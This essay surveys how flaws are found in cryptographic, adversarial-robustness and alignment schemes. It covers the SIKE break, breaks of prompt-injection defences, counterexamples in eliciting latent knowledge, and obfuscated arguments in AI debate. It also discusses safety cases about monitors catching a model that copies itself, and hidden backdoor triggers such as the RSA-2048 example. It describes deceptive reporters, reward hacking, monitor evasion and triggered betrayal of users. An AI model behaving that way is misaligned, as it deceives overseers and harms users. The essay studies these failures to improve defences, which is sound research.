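Running the attack took an hour, but discovering it took much longer. According to The Quantum Insider's *Post-Quantum Safe Algorithm Candidate Cracked in an Hour on a PC*, the attack rests on a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997. One of its main ingredients was therefore available 14 years before SIDH existed, yet specialists examined the design for eleven years without seeing how to use the theorem. Packet Storm's *Post Quantum Encryption Contender Is Taken Out By Single Core PC* quotes David Jao, who co-invented SIKE, calling the attack "really unexpected". Once the attack was public, others reproduced it quickly.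 NCC Group's *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath* describes a new version written within about a week. Checking a recovered key is quicker still, because it only requires trying the key on the message.

The SIKE break therefore supports Christiano's claim that a correct report of a flaw is easy to confirm. It offers much less support for the view that flaws are easy to find. Eleven calendar years overstate the effort spent looking for this one, since few people knew the necessary mathematics and they also worked on other things. But anyone who had judged SIKE's security in June 2022 by how long it had resisted attack would have been badly misled.

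Schneier's remark explains why cryptographers don't trust a builder's own tests and ask outsiders to attack a design for years. SIKE had that scrutiny too. The flaw lay in its underlying idea, so larger numbers could not fix it. The attack relies on extra information that the two parties share as part of the method, according to the breakers' summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *SIKE Broken* (2022). Feisty Duck's *The End of SIDH and SIKE* reports that related methods without this weakness, such as CSIDH, remained unbroken at the time, and that Rainbow, a signature method NIST had also considered, had been broken only months earlier.

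### Defences and attacks that go unpublished

Between them, the 2018 and 2020 studies at least partly broke 20 of 22 image defences. This doesn't mean that a breaker would beat 90% of all defences. Athalye and colleagues left out the two defences most likely to survive, which came with proofs, and one that claimed to resist only breakers with limited access.

Weak testing also helps a defence look publishable, because a builder who attacks their own classifier half-heartedly can report higher robustness than one who attacks it hard. Besides adversarial training, one other defence survived the 2018 study. Its builders had tested it with a strong attack and claimed only 16% accuracy against changes half the usual size. If conferences prefer impressive numbers, they will accept many defences whose flaws are common and easy to find. Carlini and colleagues observe that researchers consider these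 defences much easier to break than traditional security systems, and that breaking one no longer counts as a research contribution.

Papers that break a defence usually present only the attack that worked, which makes breaking look quicker than it was. The thirteen breaks of 2020 are less open to this objection, because Tramèr and colleagues chose the defences before attacking them, reported on all of them and described how they arrived at each attack. Builders can leave out failed attacks too. *APEX* (2026) describes protection for AI agents that use tools. Its developers tried one automated attack that barely improved on the original attacks, and they left it out of their reported stress tests because it put so little pressure on defences. They disclosed the omission, but many others presumably don't, so nobody can count how often breakers fail.

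Recent results for language models are more mixed than the image record. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports bypassing 12 recent defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. But *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences against malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads, and found that some gave real protection even against adaptive attacks. These defences mainly work on the system as a whole rather than by changing the prompt or filtering text. *AgentDyn* (2026) reports that an attack hand-designed for its test scenarios succeeded only 2.1% of the time against GPT-5-mini, and concludes that attacks now lag behind defences.

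That conclusion may be right, but the people who built classifier defences in 2018 also saw low attack success rates before anyone attacked their classifiers properly. With language models, it is harder to tell a sound defence from one that hasn't been properly attacked, because failure is less precisely defined. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, point out that progress was slow even on small changes to pictures, where everyone could agree on what counted as a break.

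## Eliciting latent knowledge: alignment proposals attacked on paper

A breaker can attack a finished classifier by running it, but many alignment schemes concern AI systems that nobody has built yet, so a breaker can attack them only with arguments. Paul Christiano, who defended AI breakers in the exchange with Wentworth, built his own research method on such arguments.

### Christiano's method

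Christiano alternates between thinking of an alignment algorithm that might work and looking for a plausible story of how it leads to an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. He also looks for stories in which the algorithm leaves the AI too costly or too weak to compete with ordinary systems. If he finds either kind of story, he changes the algorithm or drops it. Otherwise, he describes the algorithm in more detail, which makes it easier to say how it could go wrong.

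The failure story may be far-fetched. Christiano wants an algorithm that works whatever neural networks turn out to learn, so a story counts as long as it contradicts nothing he knows about the world. He guessed there was a 25–50% chance of finding a scheme for which nobody could tell such a story. That scheme could still be flawed. He expected the evidence for it to be at best some convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find a flaw, and nobody knows how many flaws those attempts would miss.

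A failure story can also have flaws. One of Christiano's candidate algorithms looks for a model of the world that people can understand and use to match the AI's predictions. In his failure story, the best model describes everything as atoms, so people could use it to predict a video without learning anything about the objects they care about. He then noticed that the story was impossible, because no computer can simulate in atomic detail a world that contains the computer itself. But when he replaced the atoms with concepts that were merely unfamiliar to people, the same difficulty came back.

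### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, applied this method to one problem, in which an AI system protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system's main component is a *predictor*, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system carries out the actions whose predicted videos look best to people.

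Some actions lead to a video that shows the diamond in the vault when it is gone. They might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it always shows the diamond. If the predictor forecasts the resulting video correctly, its calculations must somehow reflect the trick, and in that sense it knows that the diamond is gone. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of training an AI to report what it knows in this sense.

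The obvious approach is to add a *reporter*, a second part of the network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the answer. They hope that it will also answer truthfully in cases they can't follow. But two very different reporters would do perfectly in training:

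- The *direct translator* works out what the predictor's calculations imply about the diamond, and reports that.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person who watched the predicted video would believe, and reports that.

In the training cases the person is right, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same score. They differ only when a trick would fool the person, in which case the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe. If the people supplying the training answers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it copies those mistakes.

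Christiano and his co-authors count a counterexample only if the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows the answer is wrong. They have no formal definition of knowledge and set borderline cases aside. Excluding those cases makes a claimed flaw easier to check, since nobody has to decide, for example, whether a badly chipped diamond is still the same diamond.

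The breaker also simplifies the predictor, usually by supposing that it and the human both reason with a *Bayes net*, a network of variables with arrows showing which variables depend directly on which others. The human's net might have a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for what occupies each point in space. Direct translation then means checking every point to find the diamond. It becomes much harder if the predictor's concepts have no human counterparts, a problem known as *ontology mismatch*.

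No real network would be this tidy, but Christiano and colleagues argue that a network could reason this way about at least part of the world. They also argue that a scheme that fails in the tidy case is unlikely to work just because real networks are messier.

### A reporter that answers too soon

The report works through nine proposals. One penalises complicated reporters, because a human simulator has to contain a person's whole model of the world, while a direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary. The breaker supposes that the predictor's model is so large and foreign that the dictionary is longer than the description of a person. The penalty would then favour the simulator.

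A subtler proposal uses the order in which the predictor computes events. Suppose a robber steals the diamond at 2 a.m. behind a fake screen, and the screen tears at 3 a.m., so that the camera shows the theft. If the predictor computes events in order, a direct translator can answer as soon as the calculations reach the theft. A human simulator also needs the later calculations, because its answer depends on whether the video will contain a clue. The builder therefore penalizes the reporter for all the computation the predictor needs to produce whatever the reporter reads. The penalty also covers the reporter's own computation, so that the reporter can't avoid it by reading only the earliest inputs and redoing the rest itself. The direct translator should then receive a smaller penalty than the human simulator.

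The breaker responds with a more careful robber. At 1 a.m. he rigs the camera to show the diamond whatever happens, and he will steal it only if nobody can notice. By then the predictor has not worked out whether he will steal it, but its calculations already determine what a viewer will believe. A reporter can look for any argument that either the diamond will be safe or the viewer will think it is, and stop at the first one it finds. It answers "safe" at 1 a.m. and uses less computation than a reporter that waits until the predictor has worked out what happens to the diamond.

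For this to work, the breaker has to suppose that the predictor can compute what people will believe before it computes what will happen. The predictor must also be so large that stopping early saves more computation than the search for an argument uses. Finally, the shortcut has to save some computation during training, where its answers are correct. Nobody had shown that any trained network behaves this way, but the rules of the game required only that one might.

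### The prize contest

Early in 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited outsiders to play builder, proposing schemes that a breaker would try to defeat with counterexamples. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a proposal that handled every counterexample published so far, even if it did not solve the whole problem. The breaker would then need a new assumption to defeat it. The Center listed the assumptions the breaker could already make, including an arbitrarily large predictor, an arbitrarily severe ontology mismatch, and tampering that no person could ever detect.

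According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, the Center received 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and awarded $70,000. Its *ELK prize results* reports that the contest drew 197 proposals in total, and that the Center awarded $274,000 through 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each.

Sam Marks, who received the largest award in the first round, $20,000, proposed requiring the reporter to be continuous. Suppose a robber hides the theft of a diamond by raising a screen that shows a film of the untouched room. The screen takes a second to go up on the first attempt and half as long on each later one. On the tenth, it goes up in about two thousandths of a second, between two camera frames. A direct translator describes the ninth and tenth attempts almost identically, because the events are almost the same. A human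 simulator reports that the diamond is missing in the first nine and safe in the tenth. Training could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers change a lot when the predictor's internal state changes only a little.

The breaker responds with a predictor that represents the world as a list of sentences. Adding "not" to "the diamond is in the vault" barely changes the list but reverses its meaning. A direct translator has to change its answers abruptly, and a human simulator may well change them more smoothly, so the penalty favours the wrong reporter. The breaker has to assume that small changes inside the predictor can represent large changes in the world. A builder might train the predictor to use a smoother representation, but the Center was not sure that one exists in general. Even in ordinary physics, a slight change in a ball's momentum can put it somewhere quite different a few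 seconds later.

Other proposals failed in the same way, each to a different supposition about the trained model.

| Proposal | Why honesty should win | What the breaker supposed |
|---|---|---|
| Have a person operate the vault, try to fool the viewers, and supply the right answers | The operator knows about tricks that viewers miss | The reporter imitates a very thorough viewer, who would spot any trick a person could devise but not one that only an AI could |
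| Reward answers that help a second AI guess the predictor's internal state | True answers carry useful information | The reporter can send the second AI a code through its answers to questions that the video leaves open |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | An honest reporter needs only a small update at each step | At some step the predictor adopts a completely different way of predicting, and translating it costs more than simulating a person |

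Only 32 of the 197 proposals won a prize for forcing the breaker to make a new assumption. The Alignment Research Center warned that it had made many fuzzy judgement calls, so missing a prize did not reliably indicate a proposal's value. Most entries explored approaches the Center had already considered, and nobody won more than $20,000.

The Center published a counterexample to each prize-winning approach, in a survey covering about 90% of the entries. But some of the counterexamples were incomplete. One approach was to compress the predictor's state until it could be used to answer questions but not to work out what a person would believe. The Center's counterexample was a compression method built on human simulation, but it was unclear whether any computer could carry it out. One proposal in the 2021 report checks the reporter's answers for consistency across many different situations,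 and Christiano and his co-authors also called their own argument against it "very far from watertight".

### What became of the problem

In the 2021 report, Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution to ELK is possible, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. The Alignment Research Center later turned to the more basic question of how to formalise the *presumption of independence*, which means treating quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. It described this open problem as central to its approach to ELK.

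Nearly five years after the report, the problem remains open, and one class of solutions looks less promising. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) restated ELK mathematically and proved a general version of the human-simulator argument. In one of their examples, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect. Even if every label is right, an AI that learns from them may learn to predict either whether code works or what the engineer would say. These predictions differ only on code with faults the engineer would miss.

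The theorem concerns training methods that have no preference among agents that perform perfectly in training. If the engineer makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, such a method may produce an agent that imitates the engineer. A companion result covers an engineer whose mistakes in training follow a pattern that an AI can learn. In that case, every agent that performs perfectly in training imitates the engineer, because copying the mistakes earns a higher score.

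This theorem covers a whole class of proposals with a proof, whereas the contest's breaker had to answer them one family at a time. But it shows only that the bad outcome is possible, not how likely it is. Real training methods are biased towards some solutions, such as simpler ones, and an optimist can hope that these biases favour honesty. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables, which sets aside the problem of ontology mismatch. The theorem does not rule out schemes that examine the model's internals rather than only its answers. The Alignment Research Center had already told contest entrants that a solution would probably need to do this.

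Researchers still use ELK as a starting point for practical work. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model on judgements of varying quality, then asking it to act as if an ideal judge were watching. Some contest entrants had suggested a similar scheme that tagged each training answer with how careful its judge was. In the Center's counterexample, the model learns how the training data was produced and behaves badly when the tag describes a judge who could never have produced any of it. Anyone who trains a model this way therefore has a specific failure to test for.

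### Why breaking was cheap

The Center published its verdicts on all 197 proposals about three weeks after the deadline. Breaking proposals was this fast mainly because of the rules. A proposal had to produce an honest reporter for every predictor that training might yield, so the breaker could defeat it with any one predictor for which it failed to do so, as long as that predictor was consistent with the training and with known facts.

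The breaker also didn't need to run experiments, so Christiano and colleagues could test many strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement one. Counterexamples were easy to reuse. The human simulator worked against nearly every repair, sometimes as a more careful viewer and sometimes with a code hidden in its answers. This suggests a flaw in the underlying idea of training honesty by rewarding answers that people judge to be correct.

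Checking a counterexample was less straightforward because there was no script to measure accuracy and no theorem prover to accept or reject the argument. The Center proposed most of the counterexamples and also decided whether they were good enough. It insisted on unambiguous failures, which probably kept disputes rare, but an outsider who doubted that a predictor could store its knowledge as sentences had no experiment to appeal to.

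Attacks that take so little work support a weaker conclusion. A successful story shows that training does not rule out a dishonest reporter. Showing that training would produce one requires predicting what a particular network learns from particular data. Breaking a proposal on paper therefore avoids the objection that breakers need knowledge of the deployed system, but only by leaving open how likely the failure is.

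Christiano and his co-authors accepted this limit for two reasons. A scheme that works on systems of roughly human ability may fail soon afterwards, when there is no time to invent another. They also thought a worst-case solution might be easier to find, because researchers can study simple invented cases without waiting for experiments.

Another alignment researcher objected that the method can lead people away from the most promising schemes, because each speculative danger rules out more options until only a few contorted designs remain. He conjectured that a network rewarded for approaching diamonds might come to value diamonds before it could model its own training. He thought researchers should find out when that happens instead of rejecting the approach because a network might learn to game its rewards. A defender of the method answered that the builder is free to make this argument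 or run the experiment, but he doubted that experiments on today's systems would reveal the behavior of much more capable ones. Counterexamples on paper cannot settle their disagreement, which is about how far evidence from present systems applies to future ones.

### One worry against every scheme

A reader of Christiano's essay on his method asked how he ever moves between proposing an algorithm and breaking it. The reader worried that nobody can fully control what patterns of thought a training algorithm produces, or how those patterns will behave in new circumstances. This objection seemed to apply to any algorithm. If it is valid, breaking a proposal takes no effort and the builder learns nothing from it.

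Christiano answered that this worry was not yet a story, because a story has to describe how something bad happens. He may begin with a trivial version, in which the algorithm fails and a disaster follows, but then he has to say what the model is thinking and why that leads it to do harm. Sometimes the details contradict each other or something he knows about training, and he drops the story.

The reader then tried to supply a story. In it, the designers overlook some circumstance, the model learns a rule of thumb that works everywhere except in that circumstance, and then the circumstance arises. Christiano said he starts roughly there, then asks what about the rule and the circumstance makes the model dangerous. He admitted that deciding when to stop adding detail takes discretion, since nobody can specify a billion parameters one at a time. He adds detail a limited number of times, then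 accepts that the story is plausible enough. The reader did not object, but said he couldn't reproduce Christiano's judgement about when a story is good enough.

Christiano's answer separates two complaints. The first, "You have not shown that this is safe," applies to every scheme so far, because none has a certificate. The second, "This predictor would make the reporter lie, for this reason," gives the builder a specific problem to try to fix, as Marks did with the continuity requirement. But if an experienced reader can't tell when a story is finished, checking a flaw on paper takes much more skill than running a program on an input that makes it fail. Christiano compared his work to the early days of modern cryptography, when researchers told informal stories about how someone might learn a secret and only gradually turned them into exact definitions. ELK had no such definition while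 the contest was running.

### Language models play the counterexample game

AI breakers would need the same skill to attack schemes on paper. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) tested language models on a similar task from philosophy, where people also have to judge counterexamples without experiments. A philosopher wrote a simple definition for each of 20 concepts, such as "friend", "game" and "to lie". One copy of a model described a case that the definition got wrong, another copy revised the definition, and the cycle repeated.

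One definition of a game was an activity done for fun. The model's counterexample was a stressed professional poker player who is playing a game but not enjoying himself, and everyone accepted it. The model then offered children's make-believe with no fixed rules as a counterexample to a revised definition. Four of the five human raters denied that this was a game, but Claude Opus 4.5, the AI judge, accepted the counterexample and appealed to the authority of developmental psychologists.

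The five raters (the two researchers and three philosophy graduate students) judged 60 counterexamples that Opus had produced. On average they accepted 32%, while Opus accepted 60%. Comparing each rater's verdicts with Opus's gives 300 pairs of verdicts. Of these, 108 were disagreements, and in 96 of those Opus accepted a counterexample that the rater rejected. These figures imply that raters agreed with 90% of Opus's rejections but only 47% of its acceptances. Opus would therefore be useful for discarding bad counterexamples, but people would still need to check the ones it accepts.

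The human verdicts are an imperfect standard, because pairs of raters agreed on only 57% to 78% of cases. Opus 4.5 is also no longer a leading model, and newer models may judge more strictly.

The models' counterexamples also became less reliable in later rounds. When Opus played both roles, it judged 69% of the first counterexamples valid, but only 17% to 30% of those from the sixth to the tenth round. Opus was a lenient judge, so humans would probably have accepted fewer. Some decline is natural, because the early repairs remove the obvious flaws and the instructions demanded a new counterexample in every round. But the definitions didn't steadily improve either. In longer runs with a mixture of three models, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95 over 50 rounds, while its accuracy, as Opus rated it, stopped improving after the second round. The models tended to add exceptions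 for special cases instead of finding a better idea.

An automated search for flaws in alignment schemes could go wrong in the same way. If the breaker must always report a flaw and the judge is too lenient, the builder will keep repairing parts of the scheme that were never faulty. ELK's breakers largely avoided this problem by counting only blatant failures, such as a reporter that outputs "the diamond is safe" when the predictor's latent knowledge is that the vault is empty.

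## AI debate: wrong arguments whose error nobody can locate

In the counterexample game, neither the attacking nor the defending model gained anything from being right. *Debate* is a proposal to train AI systems on contests of this kind, with a human judge and a reward for the winner. It works only if the AI that is right can find the mistake in the other's argument and show it to the judge.

### Two debaters and a weaker judge

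*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a form of debate in which two AIs each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which of them said the most true and useful things, and one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One AI, Alice, suggests Alaska, and the other, Bob, suggests Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle that last point, even if they hadn't thought of any of this themselves.

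A full comparison of Alaska and Bali would also cover the beaches and the weather. These don't come up in the debate because each AI picks the point most likely to defeat the other's answer. Developers would train the AIs to win such debates against copies of themselves, and could then use the AIs' answers without holding a debate.

The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat whether this holds in a given setting as an empirical question. In their small experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two AIs argued about the digit by choosing which pixels to reveal. But both debaters could see the whole image, so the honest one always had access to the evidence against the lie.

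### What the complexity theorem assumes

A judge can use debate to check a claim that she could not check alone. Suppose Alice claims that there are 170 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are really 168. The judge can add and can tell whether a single number is prime, but she has no time to count all the primes. Alice must give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, and these must add up to 170, so at least one of them is false. Bob, the opposing debater, points out a false count, and Alice splits that half in the same way. After about ten splits, Alice's claim concerns a single number, which the judge can test.

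Irving and colleagues generalise this by proving that every question in *PSPACE* has a quick judging procedure under which perfect play leads to the right answer. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that some method can answer, however long it takes, using memory limited to a fixed power of the question's size. It contains the whole polynomial hierarchy, because each extra turn in a debate adds another switch between "there is" and "for every". A quick judge who just checks a single AI's proof can handle only questions in NP.

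The theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the example, Bob has to know at every split which half contains the lie. He can count the primes below 1,000, but for numbers hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a method that would finish in time. The same assumption appears in the paper's example of a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. The critic first names the lemma where the first mistake occurs, and the debate is only about whether that lemma is wrong.

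### What happened with human debaters

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates about physics problems in which people played all the parts. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so the problems were hard for them. At first, dishonest debaters got away with dodging questions and changing what their words meant. The researchers responded with stricter rules. One let a debater question an opponent's teammate who had not seen how the debate continued, which made it harder to reinterpret an earlier statement.

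One tactic still worked after these changes. A dishonest debater could present a long argument that was certainly wrong somewhere, although neither side could find the error. Barnes and Christiano call this an *obfuscated argument*, and as far as they could tell, a debater could build one for every physics question they were studying.

They also give a recipe in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and makes two claims:

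- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Suppose a debater defends a false statement F by claiming that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. Nobody can say which without finding out whether A is true. The debater then defends each claim with a slightly different pair. To defend A, for example, the debater picks a new statement B and claims that B implies A, and that if B implies A, then A is true. In formal logic, "B implies A" is false only when B is true and A is false, so a true claim always splits into two true ones, and a false claim splits into one true and one false. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, of which exactly one is false.

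A similar argument is possible about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. Quick tests show that it is not prime but do not reveal its factors. A dishonest debater needs only a few seconds to claim that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but no known method can reliably identify which, because such a method could also be used to find the factors.

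Barnes and Christiano don't think this argument would defeat a debate, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments that depend on factoring. They found the physics arguments harder to tell from honest ones. But a reader who asked whether other experts had tried to find the errors was told that nobody had tested this systematically, so a fresh expert might have found some of them.

### A hundred steps with one error

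Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of which must be right for the conclusion to follow, and one of them is wrong. The honest critic knows on separate grounds that the conclusion is false, but can give each step only a 1% chance of being the wrong one. If the judge has time to inspect one step, she finds the error in one debate out of a hundred and sees a correct step in the rest.

A dishonest critic can also insist that a sound argument has an error somewhere and give each step a 1% chance of being wrong. The judge inspects a step and finds it correct, just as she nearly always does when the argument is wrong. If she accepts every argument in which she sees no error, she accepts 99% of the wrong ones. But if she sides with any critic who is sure that an error exists, she will reject every sound argument as well as the wrong ones.

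Inspecting more steps helps only slowly. The last column assumes that sound and wrong arguments are equally common to begin with.

| Steps inspected | Chance of seeing the error in a wrong argument | Chance that an argument is wrong if no error appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 49.7% |
| 10 | 10% | 47% |
| 50 | 50% | 33% |
| 95 | 95% | 5% |

A judge who wants to be 95% sure must therefore read nearly everything, which is the work debate was supposed to save. Training on such debates would also go badly, because the AI that hides an error would win 99% of the time.

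The problem doesn't arise if the conclusion would still hold despite a few mistakes. Suppose it would be false only if at least 30 of the 100 steps were wrong. If it were false, inspecting ten steps at random would then find an error about 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a debate only when the argument is small enough, or robust enough, for a random search to find a flaw. They thought that many important decisions can't be justified by such arguments.

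A reader suggested that the honest debater could instead say that the whole argument looks suspicious. The reply was that an expert may be suspicious because they have solved many physics problems and sense that this approach will get messy, which is hard to justify to a layperson. OpenAI's researchers had found that models could recognise flawed answers better than they could explain the flaws, but better explanations wouldn't help here because the critic doesn't know where the error is.

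### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by requiring the arguing AI to write out its complete argument in steps that a person could judge one at a time. The other AI predicts how a person would judge each step, using what it has learned about human judgement, and points out a wrong one. A person then judges only the disputed step. If an AI drafts a contract, for example, people need to read only a small, fixed number of sentences, however long the contract is.

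The debate is "doubly efficient" because both the judge and the honest debater can do their parts in a feasible time. The theorem is that, under suitable assumptions, a fixed number of human judgements is enough to verify the result of any computation of feasible length that depends on human judgement. The honest debater needs little more effort than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Another version allows for human judgements that vary by chance, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked that version's main theorem in Lean.

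Obfuscation fails here because no step can summarize work that nobody has done. In the 100-step argument, the critic checks all 100 steps. A debater who claims that RSA-2048 has no factor below X would have to write out a division for every candidate, and there are far too many candidates.

The same requirement rules out sound arguments that are too long to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument can be short in a form that an AI can judge but impractically long in one that people can judge. The debaters must then summarize their claims and expand only the disputed parts, which brings back the problem of knowing which part to dispute.

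### Making the arguer find the error

*Prover-estimator debate* keeps the summaries but changes which side has to locate a mistake. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, call the arguing AI the prover and its critic the estimator. Again they are Alice and Bob:

1. Alice states her answer, and Bob states how likely he thinks it is to be right.
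2. Alice splits her claim into subclaims that together would settle it.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims.
4. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. That subclaim becomes the new claim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.
5. When the claim is simple enough, a person judges it.

Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she correctly said whether his probability was too high or too low, and loses the same amount if she was wrong. Humans don't give a verdict until the final round, so in earlier rounds the rules compare Bob's probability for a claim with what his probabilities for its subclaims imply. Bob is therefore penalized for contradicting himself if Alice notices.

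Suppose Alice presents the wrong 100-step argument. Bob says that exactly one step is wrong and that it is equally likely to be any of them, so he gives each step a 99% chance of being right. Alice picks a step and says that 99% is too low. She gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the remaining case, so her average gain is zero. Bob lost the original game because he couldn't find the error, but in this version Alice would have to find it to gain anything on average, and she can't find it either.

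Bob can make the same claim about a sound argument. An honest Alice then gains only 0.01 whichever step she picks, which is a very small reward for being right about every step. The guarantee for honest provers therefore needs a condition called *stability*. A decomposition is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim's answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε, so a small ρ means a robust argument.

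For example, suppose 60 of 90 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies do. Overturning any 15 of the 60 would defeat the claim. If we choose the 15 at random, each study has a 25% chance of being overturned, while the claim is certain to be defeated, so ρ = 100%/25% = 4. In the 100-step argument, changing one randomly chosen step is enough to defeat the conclusion. Each step has a 1% chance of being changed, so ρ = 100. Repeatedly splitting the argument in half doesn't help, because each split has ρ = 2, which compounds to 128 over seven levels.

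The theorem guarantees an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) to a prover who answers every subclaim correctly and uses a stable decomposition, where d is the number of levels of splitting. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this is 1/256. For any prover, there is also an estimator that limits her average reward to roughly 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly. This estimator needs only moderately more computation than the prover, and it works even when her arguments are obfuscated.

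The protocol needs stability only to protect honest provers. It still can't distinguish a sound 100-step chain from an obfuscated one, and it tends to reject both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a program such as Lean to check mathematical steps, and debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

The result has other limits. Each additional subclaim in a split multiplies the bound on the estimator's computation by about eight, so Alice can split a claim into only a few parts at a time. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but constructing it by the proof's procedure requires already knowing the right answers, so developers would have to find one through training. The guarantee also applies to averages over many questions, so it offers little protection if a single wrong answer could be disastrous.

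The theorem itself had a mistake in an earlier preprint, which defined stability using the wrong kind of probability. Three researchers who are now coauthors found and repaired the error. People can evidently find a flaw in a delicate argument, though those who wrote the preprint had missed this one.

### Experiments with language models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models (1 to 8 billion parameters) to play prover and estimator. The models debated answers to questions about long passages, and a stronger language model judged the final claims. Training achieved almost nothing. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed at about 60%, and the prover's behaviour barely changed. In a sample debate, the subclaims were barely related to the claims they were meant to support.

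Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and how models learn, rather than to scale, but their evidence doesn't establish this. They themselves list small models and limited computing power among the likely causes, and the protocol's incentives can have little effect on a prover that cannot write relevant subclaims. They also did not measure obfuscation, and they kept the debates shallow, which excluded the long chains where obfuscation is most likely to arise.

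Other experiments have been more encouraging about debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports on models trained on mathematics problems with a language model as judge. When a single model trained on the judge's scores, the scores kept rising while its true accuracy peaked and then fell. Training with debate reduced this problem. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate on code, logic and mathematics helped more than one-sided advice, but only if the judge was above a certain level of ability. We can't infer from gains on problems with known answers how debate would handle an argument whose error neither side can find, and the human debates of 2020 are still better evidence on that question than these experiments.

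### A long argument that a scheme is safe

Developers may want to justify using a powerful AI with a *safety case*, a structured argument that the system is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one in which debate is part of the scheme. Such arguments can easily become long, and a single wrong step may undermine them.

Suppose a 100-step safety case concludes that a monitoring program will catch every attempt by a model to copy itself to another computer. A breaker has a separate proof that no monitor of this size can catch every attempt. The breaker knows that the safety case is wrong, but may be unable to name the wrong step or produce an attempt that the monitor would miss. If only one step is wrong and reviewers ask the builder to defend a randomly chosen step, he will have a good answer 99 times out of 100.

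A counterexample would often also reveal the wrong step. Anyone who has the factors of RSA-2048 can see at once whether the claim about numbers below X is false. Similarly, reviewers could take an attempt that escapes the monitor and follow it through the safety case until they reach a step that is false for it. But finding a wrong step doesn't necessarily lead to a counterexample, because the scheme may be sound even if the argument fails to certify it.

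Reviewers who reject a scheme only when the breaker can locate a specific error will sometimes approve an unsafe one, but if they take the breaker's word that an error exists, a dishonest breaker can block any scheme. When a failure would be catastrophic, wrongly rejecting a scheme is usually better than wrongly approving one. A builder can make wrongful rejection less likely by having a program check the argument's logical steps, and by supporting the conclusion with independent lines of evidence so that it does not depend on every step being right.

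## Hidden triggers: failures that exist but cannot be produced on demand

A breaker who cannot name the wrong step in a safety case could still show that the case is wrong by producing an actual failure. But a breaker may know exactly what would make a model fail and still be unable to cause the failure. A *hidden trigger* is a rare input or condition that makes a model misbehave, though it behaves well otherwise. Some hidden triggers are inputs that nobody knows how to write down.

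### Waiting for the factors of RSA-2048

Christiano proposed extending adversarial training from image classifiers to advanced AI. A second AI would search for inputs on which the first behaves unacceptably, and training would penalise the first for each one. He also described a model that would defeat this method. It behaves perfectly until its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, the 617-digit number from the debate example, and then it turns against its users. Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, which develops Christiano's proposal, uses the same example.

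Nobody has published the factors, and a random number of the right length has roughly a one in 10^308 chance of being one of them. The breaker would have to find them, even though the model can check them with one multiplication.

The trigger may still occur one day. If someone factors RSA-2048 and publishes the result, a model that reads the news will see it. The flaw could therefore have a substantial chance of appearing during use, even though tests have practically no chance of revealing it.

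If the model were an ordinary program, its author could avoid the flaw by not writing the check, and a reviewer could point to the line that causes it. Nobody writes a neural network's behaviour line by line, so its builder may not know there is a check to leave out.

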